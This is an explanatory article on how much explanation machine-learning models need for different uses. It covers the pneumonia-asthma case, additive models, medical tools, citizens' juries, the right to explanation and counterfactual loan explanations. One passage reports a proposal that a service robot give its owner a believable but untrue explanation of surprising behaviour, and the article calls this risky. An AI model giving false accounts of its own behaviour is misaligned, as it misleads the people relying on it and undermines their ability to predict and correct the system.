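# How much explanation a machine-learning model needs for its purpose, and when unverified reliance on its inputs is acceptable

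## What it means to explain a model, and why its use matters

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from examples. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk, and lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Explaining a model means describing how its inputs lead to its outputs. This is easy for some models because the whole calculation fits on a page. For others, such as neural networks, an engineer can print every number in the model and still be unable to say why it rated one patient riskier than another. How much that matters depends on how people intend to use the output. A medical project from the 1990s has become the usual example.

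### Pneumonia and asthma

The project, run from Pittsburgh, aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, where care is cheaper and patients are more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained and tested eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. Each record had 46 findings, such as age, other diseases, blood tests and chest X-ray results. About 11% of the patients died. The team used 9,847 cases for training and the other 4,352 for testing.

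*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which learned if-then rules, produced a strange rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher than average. If a model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk is used to guide admissions, it will recommend sending home some of the people who most need hospital care.

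The project's papers on these inpatients do not include the asthma rule, so the story of its discovery depends on a later account by Caruana, who had worked on the original study. The pattern is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, though the size of their lead depends on the data. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Caruana and colleagues give 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. Those numbers match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005),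 which studied 2,287 patients who were not among the 14,199 inpatients and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Even for those patients, the gap overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.774 with 1,601 training cases but 0.828 with only 1,200, and the team thought a fault in how it had selected variables might explain the lower score. A set of readable rules reached 0.851, statistically no worse than the network's 0.863. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

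The team still chose not to try the network on patients. Since the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, but the team could have repaired that by retraining without the asthmatic patients or dropping asthma from the inputs. They worried more about what else the network had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, the network might rate pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have known to look. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive. The project went forward with models of that sort.

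### One term, two uses

Records of past patients reflect the care those patients received. For a patient with given findings, a model trained on them estimates

P(death | findings) = Σ P(care | findings) × P(death | findings, care),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care that hospitals gave. For asthmatic patients a large share of the weight falls on intensive care, and the estimate comes out low. An insurer who wants to forecast deaths under current practice needs exactly this quantity. For that purpose the asthma term is correct, and removing it would make the forecast worse.

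A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the patient's risk of death if sent home. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so the data held no direct evidence of that risk. The project's researchers knew this by 1995, when Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that a model built on inpatients had really learned to predict inpatient mortality. They therefore named its two outputs "low risk" and "high risk". Two years later, Cooper and colleagues stated that a home-or-hospital decision would require assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. That assumption fails for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would test it, but Cooper and colleagues judged such a trial unethical and suggested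 randomising which clinicians had access to the model instead.

In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana wrote that a model's correctness depends on how people will use it, and that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Testing does not reveal the problem because the test set comes from the same hospitals as the training data. A model that rates asthma as protective therefore scores better on the test set, and the repair that makes it safer for admissions will, if anything, lower its accuracy slightly.

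On a rival reading, the asthma case has little to do with whether people can read the model. Calling the asthma term an error assumes that the model should estimate risk apart from current medical practice, but records of treated patients could never have supported such an estimate for any patient. If the data had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma without intensive care is dangerous. On this view, the remedy is to work out which judgments a dataset can support, test the model on the specific decision it will inform, and forbid other uses. A readable model may even do harm by leading people to mistake its associations for causes. This argument is part of a wider case for putting tested accuracy ahead of explanation in medicine.

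Much of this seems right. Ambrosino and colleagues found the general flaw by thinking about where the records came from, without looking inside a model. But it was the readable rule that singled out asthma. Testing the model on the actual decision is also hard when the most direct test is unethical. Reading a model, though, only helps if somebody notices the problem. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered predicted risk, probably because those patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both, even though they had readable models.

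### Reading and editing an additive model

The model that brought these patterns out is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes a risk score,

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The intercept b sets the average risk. Each f is a curve that the training algorithm draws from the data, one per input, with no requirement that it be straight; logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The algorithm fits the single-input curves first. It then ranks all possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the best few. For pneumonia it kept 10 pairs out of 1,035, which made 56 terms with the 46 curves. A pair appears as a coloured map instead of a curve.

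The scores are log-odds, so a baseline death rate of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2. An input that adds 1 point raises the score to about −1.2 and the probability of death to about 23%.

An expert reads a curve by its height, which is positive where the input raises the predicted risk and negative where it lowers it. The age curve stays near −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. It jumps slightly at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a possible reason for the first jump. The second may reflect a change in how doctors treat the very old, or it may be an accident of the fit. The researchers also refitted the model on 100 resamples of the data, and the spread of the results gives a rough idea of which details to believe. The dip in risk after age 100 rests on very few patients and is probably noise.

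Sometimes an odd pattern in a model comes from how the data were recorded. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever coded the data had entered every normal value as zero, which was also the code for a missing value.

Because the model adds up separate terms, an expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma adds risk, without changing the others. The algorithm also centres each curve on zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the model's average score. The right height for a new curve has to come from medical knowledge, because the data cannot supply it. Caruana advises leaving suspect inputs in during training and editing afterwards. If asthma is left out from the start, the model can learn the same pattern through related inputs such as wheezing, where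 it is much harder to see.

None of this required giving up accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with logistic regression and with two hard-to-read methods that combine many decision trees. They ran the comparison on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
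|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences are small, and both tasks use tables of named clinical measurements. This kind of additive model would be of little use on a photograph, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

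### The terms

A model's *intended use* is the decision it is meant to inform, including who makes that decision, for which population, and with what consequences. Forecasting deaths for an insurer and choosing which patients to admit are different intended uses, even if the model and the patients are the same.

*Input reliance* is how much changing a given part of a model's input changes its output. If switching asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, the model relies on asthma. A *sensible input* is one that people who know the domain accept as a legitimate basis for the decision. Asthma is a sensible input for admissions decisions because any doctor would want to know about it, but the model still used it in the wrong direction. People therefore need to know both which inputs a model relies on and whether each one raises or lowers the output.

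A *shortcut* is an input that predicts the label (the recorded outcome) in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task, and that may not predict it elsewhere. In the pneumonia data, a missing value for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, is a likely shortcut. Patients missing this value had lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. A hospital that tests everyone would have no missing values, so the signal would disappear. Models that read chest radiographs have used more striking shortcuts.

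An *opaque model* has a computation that people cannot follow well enough to say why it gives its outputs. The 2005 pneumonia predictor, for example, averaged ten networks of 15,104 weights each. An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form that its computation serves as the explanation. Some models fall between the two. The additive model for readmission had more than 4,000 terms, and although each one is readable, few people will read them all.

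For an opaque model, the alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. In an early example, *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999) used the trained network itself to measure which past patients most resembled a new one, and presented those patients as the explanation. A doctor can understand this kind of explanation, but one who sees several similar asthmatic patients, all of whom survived, may be reassured by a pattern that should cause alarm.

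*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes. The curves of an additive model are faithful because they are the computation. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, so someone has to check it. Faithfulness concerns only the model. The asthma curve, for example, describes the model perfectly but would badly mislead anyone who took it for a fact about asthma.

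A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole, as the 56 pneumonia terms do together. A *local explanation* covers one output. In the readmission study, two patients each had a predicted risk of about 93%. For one, the largest contributions came from repeated hospital stays, 19 in the past year. For the other, they came from chemotherapy and immune-suppressing drugs, a sign that a cancer might not be responding to treatment. A doctor planning the two discharges would want to know this difference, which the predicted risk alone doesn't show.

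The pneumonia case raises two separate questions. The first is how much explanation a given use needs, of what kind, and for whom. An insurer forecasting deaths may need very little beyond good evidence of accuracy, while a hospital deciding on admissions needs at least enough to find the asthma term. The second is whether anyone may use a model in a state of *unverified reliance*, when no inspection or test has shown whether it relies on sensible inputs. The Pittsburgh team faced this question with its neural network. They could infer one bad pattern from a different model but had no way to list the others, so they declined to use the network. On the inpatient data, this meant accepting an AUC about 0.02 lower. Had the network been far better than any readable model, refusing it would also have harmed patients through worse decisions about who needed a bed.

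## Working out how much explanation a use requires

A team can work out how much explanation a use needs before it picks a model or an explanation method, by settling five points in order:

1. The decision. What will the output change, for which people, and who has the final say?
2. The recipient. Who will receive the explanation, what do they already know, and how much time do they have?
3. The question. What does that person need to find out?
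4. The action. What can they do differently once they have the answer?
5. The harm. What happens if the explanation is wrong, and what happens if there is none?

Two people dealing with the same event can need different explanations. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver has a moment to decide whether to take over, and needs only a warning that the car has not recognised the cyclist. An engineer who investigates afterwards has to find out why the car missed the cyclist in order to fix the fault. This requires a detailed record of what each part of the system did, which the driver could not make sense of.

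The fifth point has two halves because a wrong explanation can do more damage than a missing one. A driver with no information may watch the road more closely, while a driver whose display wrongly shows that the car has seen a cyclist may not brake. On the fourth point, an explanation that changes nobody's actions has little practical value, though people may still feel entitled to one.

Beaudouin and colleagues start from the context, which includes the audience, the operating conditions, the possible harm and the law. They then look at the available techniques and choose global and local explanations with the costs in mind. They count seven kinds of cost, including that of creating and storing logs, and argue that an explanation is worth giving only when its total benefit to society exceeds its costs. This test works well for an engineer's logs but is harder to apply to someone refused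 a bank loan, because the chance to contest a decision has no obvious price. Where the law grants a right to reasons, the bank must give them even if the costs exceed the benefits.

### Where the need comes from

The usual test of a model compares its predictions with known outcomes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) infers that people who also ask for an explanation must want something the test score doesn't measure. He attributes this demand to a mismatch between the training objective and the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to find productive people and to choose them lawfully and ethically, but nobody has a good way to express the legal and ethical aims as a number to maximise. Conditions can also change after training, sometimes because people act on the model, as would happen if hospitals sent asthmatic patients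 home because a model rated them low-risk. Lipton adds that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly argue that the need for explanation comes from an incomplete specification of the problem. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's location, which engineers can measure and plan around. An incomplete specification leaves a gap that nobody has measured. For example, a designer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, a lender may want fair decisions without being able to define fairness fully, and a medical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the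 treatment.

Both accounts explain why a good test score may not be enough, but neither shows that an explanation will provide what the score lacks. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. A better test or a clinical trial may help more, and people can overlook flaws even in a readable model, as the pneumonia team did.

### Systems that seem to need no explanation

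Doshi-Velez and Kim name three systems that can do without explanations: ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Mistakes in aircraft collision avoidance can have significant consequences, so the case for that system must rest on validation, and on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

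The need for explanation seems to depend on who is asking. A postal service can count the letters that its sorting machine misdirects, and nobody needs a reason for each one. But if letters for one town start arriving at the wrong depot, the engineer who has to fix the machine wants to know what it is misreading. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) likewise traces the need for an explanation to somebody's lack of understanding. Its example is a smart coffee machine, whose customers, maintenance workers and developers form separate audiences. Ward writes in *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guide for safety-critical systems, that developers mostly need global explanations, while end users and accident investigators need local ones.

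The exceptions therefore apply to particular uses of a machine, and the same machine can have another use that needs more explanation. The reply has limits, though, because if every puzzled person created a requirement, every system would need explaining and the term "requirement" would be meaningless. Even the engineer may manage without an explanation, by collecting the misrouted envelopes, retraining the model on them and checking that the errors stop. An explanation is much more useful when those envelopes have nothing obvious in common, or when the repair must also work for mail unlike any the engineer has collected.

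An exception can also lapse. Validation covers the conditions in which it took place, and a new style of envelope may fall outside them.

### Matching the explanation to the purpose

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) classifies explanations by source, depth and scope, providing a vocabulary for stating what kind of explanation a use requires.

*Source* is where the information comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the process that produced the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation may rest only on the system's visible behaviour. *Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. A shallower explanation describes how the model used its inputs, and a deeper one also covers how training led the model to use them that way. Even at the shallower level, a list of the inputs that mattered is less informative than an account of how they mattered.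 *Scope* is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or helps people understand how the system behaves more generally, which is close to the distinction between local and global.

The depth of an explanation matters most when something has gone wrong. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the answer shows where in the picture the problem lies. An explanation that traces the mistake to the training data may also suggest what else the robot will misidentify and how to prevent it. Like the pixel map, the asthma rule showed what the model did but not why.

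Sheh and Monteath want introspective explanations for correcting faults and for legal accountability, because a rationalisation can match everything a system has done so far and still have little to do with the actual fault. They ask for less when the aim is to make users comfortable. They suggest that if a service robot does something surprising, a believable explanation may serve its owner better than the true one, provided it fits the behaviour the owner is likely to see. This advice is risky if the owner will later rely on the explanation, because a false but plausible reason for a detour could lead the owner to expect the wrong thing when conditions change.

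People also ask different kinds of question. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, lists why, why-not, what-if and how-to questions, and questions about general patterns. Combined with the five points above, these kinds of question lead to different requirements for six common purposes. One is *recourse*, finding out what one could change to get a different decision.

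| Purpose | Question | Scope | Faithfulness needed | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine prediction | How often is the output right for cases like these? | No explanation of single outputs | None, if nobody relies on an explanation | Error rates measured where the model is in use; monitoring for change |
| Fault-finding | What caused this error, and where else will it occur? | Local, then global | High, and deep enough to reach the training data | Interpretable model; intervention tests; tracing errors to training examples |
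| Acting on an output | Should I follow this output in this case? | Local | High for whatever the user sees, even if the account is partial | Contributions from an interpretable model; tested feature attributions; warnings about unfamiliar cases |
| Recourse | What could I change to get a different decision? | Local | Strict on one point: the stated change must work | Counterfactual explanations checked against the model |
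| Contesting a decision | Did the decision rest on a wrong or unlawful ground? | Local, plus global for discrimination | High, with no important reason left out | Record of inputs and reasons; interpretable model; intervention tests; comparisons between groups |
| Scientific claims | What pattern did the model find, and is it true of the world? | Global | High, but never enough alone | Interpretable model or tested global explanation, followed by experiments |

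After a refusal, a person may seek recourse, for example by reapplying, or may contest the decision, and the two require different information. A counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to differ for the output to change, can help someone reapply even if it leaves out most of the model's workings. It may not be enough for someone contesting the decision, because they cannot challenge reasons they have not been shown.

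Lipton's example of a linear model for predicting flu shows why scientific claims need more than an explanation that is faithful to the model. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A weight can therefore describe its model correctly but misstate the vaccine's effect.

Opaque models are least suited to purposes that need a global and highly faithful explanation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that people easily understand a sum of a few factors, but no such sum can faithfully describe a whole neural network across all its inputs. A simple summary can cover a small region of inputs or a few of the network's layers. A team that needs more has reason to prefer an interpretable model or to test the network's behaviour directly.

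### Three medical uses

Most of these purposes arise in medicine, sometimes within one hospital. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) therefore rejects a single standard for medical AI and examines particular tools. The differences are clear in image reconstruction, emergency calls and treatment choice.

A hospital can shorten an MRI scan by taking fewer measurements and having a neural network reconstruct the full image. The radiologist needs to know whether the image shows what is really in the body. Engineers can test this by taking complete scans, discarding some of the measurements, running the network on the rest and comparing the results with the complete images. Explaining the brightness of each pixel would not help to establish whether the image is accurate. The network could smooth away a small tumour or add a structure that is not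 there. An average error across the whole image could hide either mistake, so the comparison should include small abnormalities. With that evidence, the radiologist may need no explanation of individual images beyond a warning where the reconstruction is unreliable.

Emergency calls leave much less time. Hildt describes a neural network in Copenhagen that analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving reasons. In a study of recorded calls, it recognised a significantly larger share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers had, and recognised them faster, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct. In a later randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them.

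Hildt thinks the lack of explanation could have played an essential role, but notes that no study had investigated the cause. Poor training or the number of false alarms could also be responsible. A dispatcher has seconds to decide whether to trust an alert, and can respond by asking the caller another question or starting instructions for resuscitation. A long list of weighted words would get in the way. The phrase that set off the alert, or the share of such alerts that turn out to be correct, might fit into the time available. Another trial would have to test whether either changes what dispatchers do. For a specific application, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of test, in which real users do the real task. They also suggest a demanding comparison with how much the users would gain from an explanation written by a person.

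Treatment choice usually allows more time and calls for more explanation. With the system designed to lower cholesterol, the doctor and patient need to know its objective and which facts about the patient favoured the recommended drug. A patient who stopped taking a similar drug because of its side effects can then point out that the recommendation does not account for this. Faithfulness matters a great deal here because a false reason could persuade the patient to accept the wrong drug. Even a faithful explanation would not establish that the drug works better than the alternatives. The doctor needs evidence about the effects of treatment for that.

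### What two citizens' juries preferred

People affected by a decision may weigh explanation differently from the professionals who make the decision. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, to choose between accuracy and explainability. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, the jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses and discussed the issues. Each juror received £500.

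The jurors considered four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision based on the risk of reoffending. For each use, they chose between three systems. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

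| Use | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B and the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

Many of the jurors' reasons concerned what a person could do with an explanation. In the stroke and kidney transplant cases, they thought about saving lives and avoiding rejected transplants. One group compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they've won but not the order in which the balls came out. A rejected job applicant could use feedback to do better next time, and an explanation might help an offender change direction. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal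 justice, and expected explanations to help people find and challenge the bias. Some replied that human decisions in those fields are often biased too, and that an AI system might correct them.

The results give good reason to doubt that patients always want an explanation even when it means less accuracy. They are weaker evidence about medicine in general, because the juries considered explanations for the person affected and not for the doctor or the engineer. One juror wrote that the reasons behind a kidney match matter only when a case goes wrong and an enquiry begins. An explanation for an enquiry has a different purpose and a different recipient.

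The organisers also set the accuracy levels themselves to create a clear choice. Jurors could take System C's superior accuracy as given, but a hospital would have to establish it and consider whether a shortcut had inflated the test results. Not every use requires that choice. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simpler models are sometimes equally accurate, as the additive models were for pneumonia. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, a kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke for the people affected, while in the others, recruitment staff and criminal justice experts spoke as users of the systems.

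### Two common errors

It is a mistake to demand the same level of explanation for every use. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't ask how much accuracy they would give up for it. A rule based on that preference could deprive patients of accuracy that the jurors wanted to keep. According to Zhong, the EU's data protection regulation and its AI Act don't require the same kind of explanation for every output either, and their transparency requirements depend on the application.

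van der Veer and colleagues suggest that policymakers set different rules for different domains. That is better than one rule for everything, but a domain is still too broad a unit. A rule that exempted medicine because patients prefer accuracy would also exempt the hospital from finding out why its pneumonia model rates asthma as protective.

The other error is to choose an explanation method before deciding what question it should answer. Hildt describes a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four categories, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Each network classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. The researchers then applied LIME, a popular feature-attribution method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction by approximating the model around that prediction. The brain regions it highlighted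 overlapped only partly across the networks. A developer might reasonably investigate that difference. It is much less useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has early Alzheimer's disease or a milder impairment, because the highlighted regions don't show which network to trust.

Mucsányi and colleagues repeat a criticism that researchers throughout the field design explanations from their own intuition instead of from what the audience needs. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) propose that data scientists begin with a questionnaire about the business process, the recipient's background, the information that person wants and any constraints, such as privacy. They would then compare the answers with a standard description of each available method. No general rule exists for matching needs to methods, because one need can depend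 on several properties of a method and one property can serve several needs. The same difficulty applies to any table that pairs purposes with methods. Vermeire and colleagues had refined their questionnaire on actual cases, but had not yet tested whether the methods it led to satisfied the people who had asked for an explanation.

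## Explanations for people affected by a decision

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know whether the bank should be using its model at all (justification), how to succeed next time (recourse), or whether this refusal was a mistake (contestability). Huang and Grote (2026) treat these as separate aims in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

*Justification* concerns the model as a whole and everyone it may decide about. The bank and its developers have to show that the model is reliable and that it uses legitimate grounds. Applicants cannot reasonably check this themselves, because doing so takes statistical expertise and results from many cases. They can expect an assurance that competent people have checked it, though the decision in any one case may still be mistaken.

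A person who seeks *recourse* assumes the refusal was sound and tries to change a future decision, while a person who *contests* a decision tries to change one already made. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review or a rerun as revocation. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, not prove the decision wrong.

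An applicant who contests a refusal is also in a weaker position than one who seeks recourse. She has to find the error herself, and the bank may prefer that she doesn't, because it can lose trust or money by admitting a mistake. Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions, for simplicity. If a loan officer has the final say, the applicant also needs to know how the officer interpreted the model's output.

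### The case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that many institutions owe explanations to the people their decisions affect. On this account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives would, and the burdens it imposes must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

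People affected by a decision have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning their lives around them, and holding decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly. This interest matters most where people cannot realistically avoid an institution's power. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model for evaluating teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Without an explanation, a teacher cannot work towards the standard or show that the city misapplied it.

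Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfairness. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. Every application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known how to interpret it. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking that the test was relevant to the job.

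The right therefore covers two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it. A *causal* explanation describes what generally causes the outcome that the rule rewards, such as the circumstances in which people repay their loans. Neither kind includes the calculation behind an individual decision.

A general description of a system can expose errors in individual cases. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so somebody who earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Many people with seasonal or irregular work received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

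Vredenburgh considers the objection that institutions can't afford to honor the right to explanation, since a simple explanation may leave out what the person needs and a detailed one tailored to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use it. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

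Some systems may be too complex for even a rough description of their rules to be accurate. Vredenburgh would forbid using such a system to impose serious harms or distribute things people are entitled to if those people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. For other benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough, provided they leave competing applicants equally well placed.

### Objections to the right

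Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that people could get the explanations they need. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her short loan history was the deciding factor. Loan history might matter because it shows how responsibly someone borrows, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair, so she also needs to know why loan history counted. With an opaque model, even the deciding factor may be impossible to identify, and Taylor thinks it makes little sense to ask an automated system for reasons.

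The last point weakens Vredenburgh's proposal less than it may seem to, because a bank can give reasons for its rules even if its software cannot. Taylor replies that institutions usually keep such reasons secret, but a duty to explain would target that secrecy. The remaining issue is the burden of disclosure, which Taylor expects to be heavy because the right to an explanation would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced.

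Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, for example by checking whether they consistently favour the rich. Such checks can reveal harm to a group even if nobody understands the model. They do much less for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment, because one wrong refusal barely changes the totals. Taylor accepts that it's unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

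In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to an explanation is in most cases superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a general right. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies. The disagreement is partly an empirical one about how many bad decisions other safeguards would catch.

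Critics also doubt that laypeople can use explanations of algorithms, because interpreting them takes both statistical skill and knowledge of the field. Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid this problem. "You would have received the loan if you had earned $5,000 more" requires no statistics to understand, and a bank can produce the sentence easily.

### How a counterfactual explanation is computed

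An algorithm starts from the applicant's data, x, and looks for a changed version, x′, that the model would approve. Among the versions it finds, it picks the closest:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "approve" and x′ ∈ A.

Here f is the model, d is a measure of distance and A is the set of permitted changes. One can run the search by submitting changed data and recording the outputs, without understanding the model.

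Distance needs a definition because a dollar of income and a missed payment are not comparable. One option is to divide each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants, s, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ.

Which input changes an explanation may suggest depends on its purpose. For recourse, it should not suggest changing a person's age, since no one can act on that advice. Designers may also prefer explanations that change only a few inputs.

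Suppose a lender computes

score = 2 × income (in units of $10,000) − 3 × missed payments,

and approves applicants who score at least 8. An applicant earns $50,000 and has one missed payment on file, so her score is 10 − 3 = 7 and the lender refuses her. Several changes to her file are worth comparing.

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $54,000 | 1 | 7.8 | Refused |
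| $55,000 | 1 | 8 | Approved |
| $50,000 | 0 | 10 | Approved |
| $40,000 | 0 | 8 | Approved |

If the typical spread is $20,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, earning $5,000 more is a change of 0.25 and removing the missed payment is a change of 1. The algorithm therefore reports that she would have got the loan with an income of $55,000. This is valid recourse because she will get the loan if she earns that much next year and neither the rest of her file nor the model changes.

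But the missed payment was recorded in error. With a correct file, she would have scored 10 and could have earned $10,000 less and still been approved. The advice doesn't mention missed payments, so she may spend a year working towards a pay rise she didn't need.

A different measure of distance could have exposed the mistake. If this lender's applicants earned similar amounts, with a spread of only $4,000, the extra income would count as a change of 1.25, and removing the missed payment would be the smaller change. An applicant who knew she had never missed a payment would then see that something was wrong. But a lender offering recourse would probably exclude that change, because nobody can go back and make a payment on time, and the error would stay hidden from the applicant.

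The search for recourse usually treats inputs as if each could change alone. Suppose the lender also subtracts one point from anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. The applicant moves to a new employer for the extra $5,000, scores 11 − 3 − 1 = 7, and is refused again. Huang and Grote describe a proposed remedy, which is to search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest set of data, using a causal model to work out what else the action would change. The lender then needs to know how its inputs affect one another, which it cannot learn from the scoring formula.

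### Which faulty decisions counterfactuals expose

Counterfactuals are most effective for challenging direct discrimination. If a model would have offered someone an interview had he been white, with everything else in his file unchanged, he has clear grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview. A search for the smallest change might return only the experience. The counterfactual about race is evidence of how the model treated him, but it does not establish that the model disadvantages a whole group.

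The check takes much longer when there are several protected attributes. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 3 for two attributes and 1,023 for ten. The test can also miss indirect discrimination. If a model relies on postcodes in a segregated city, changing the person's recorded race may not change the refusal.

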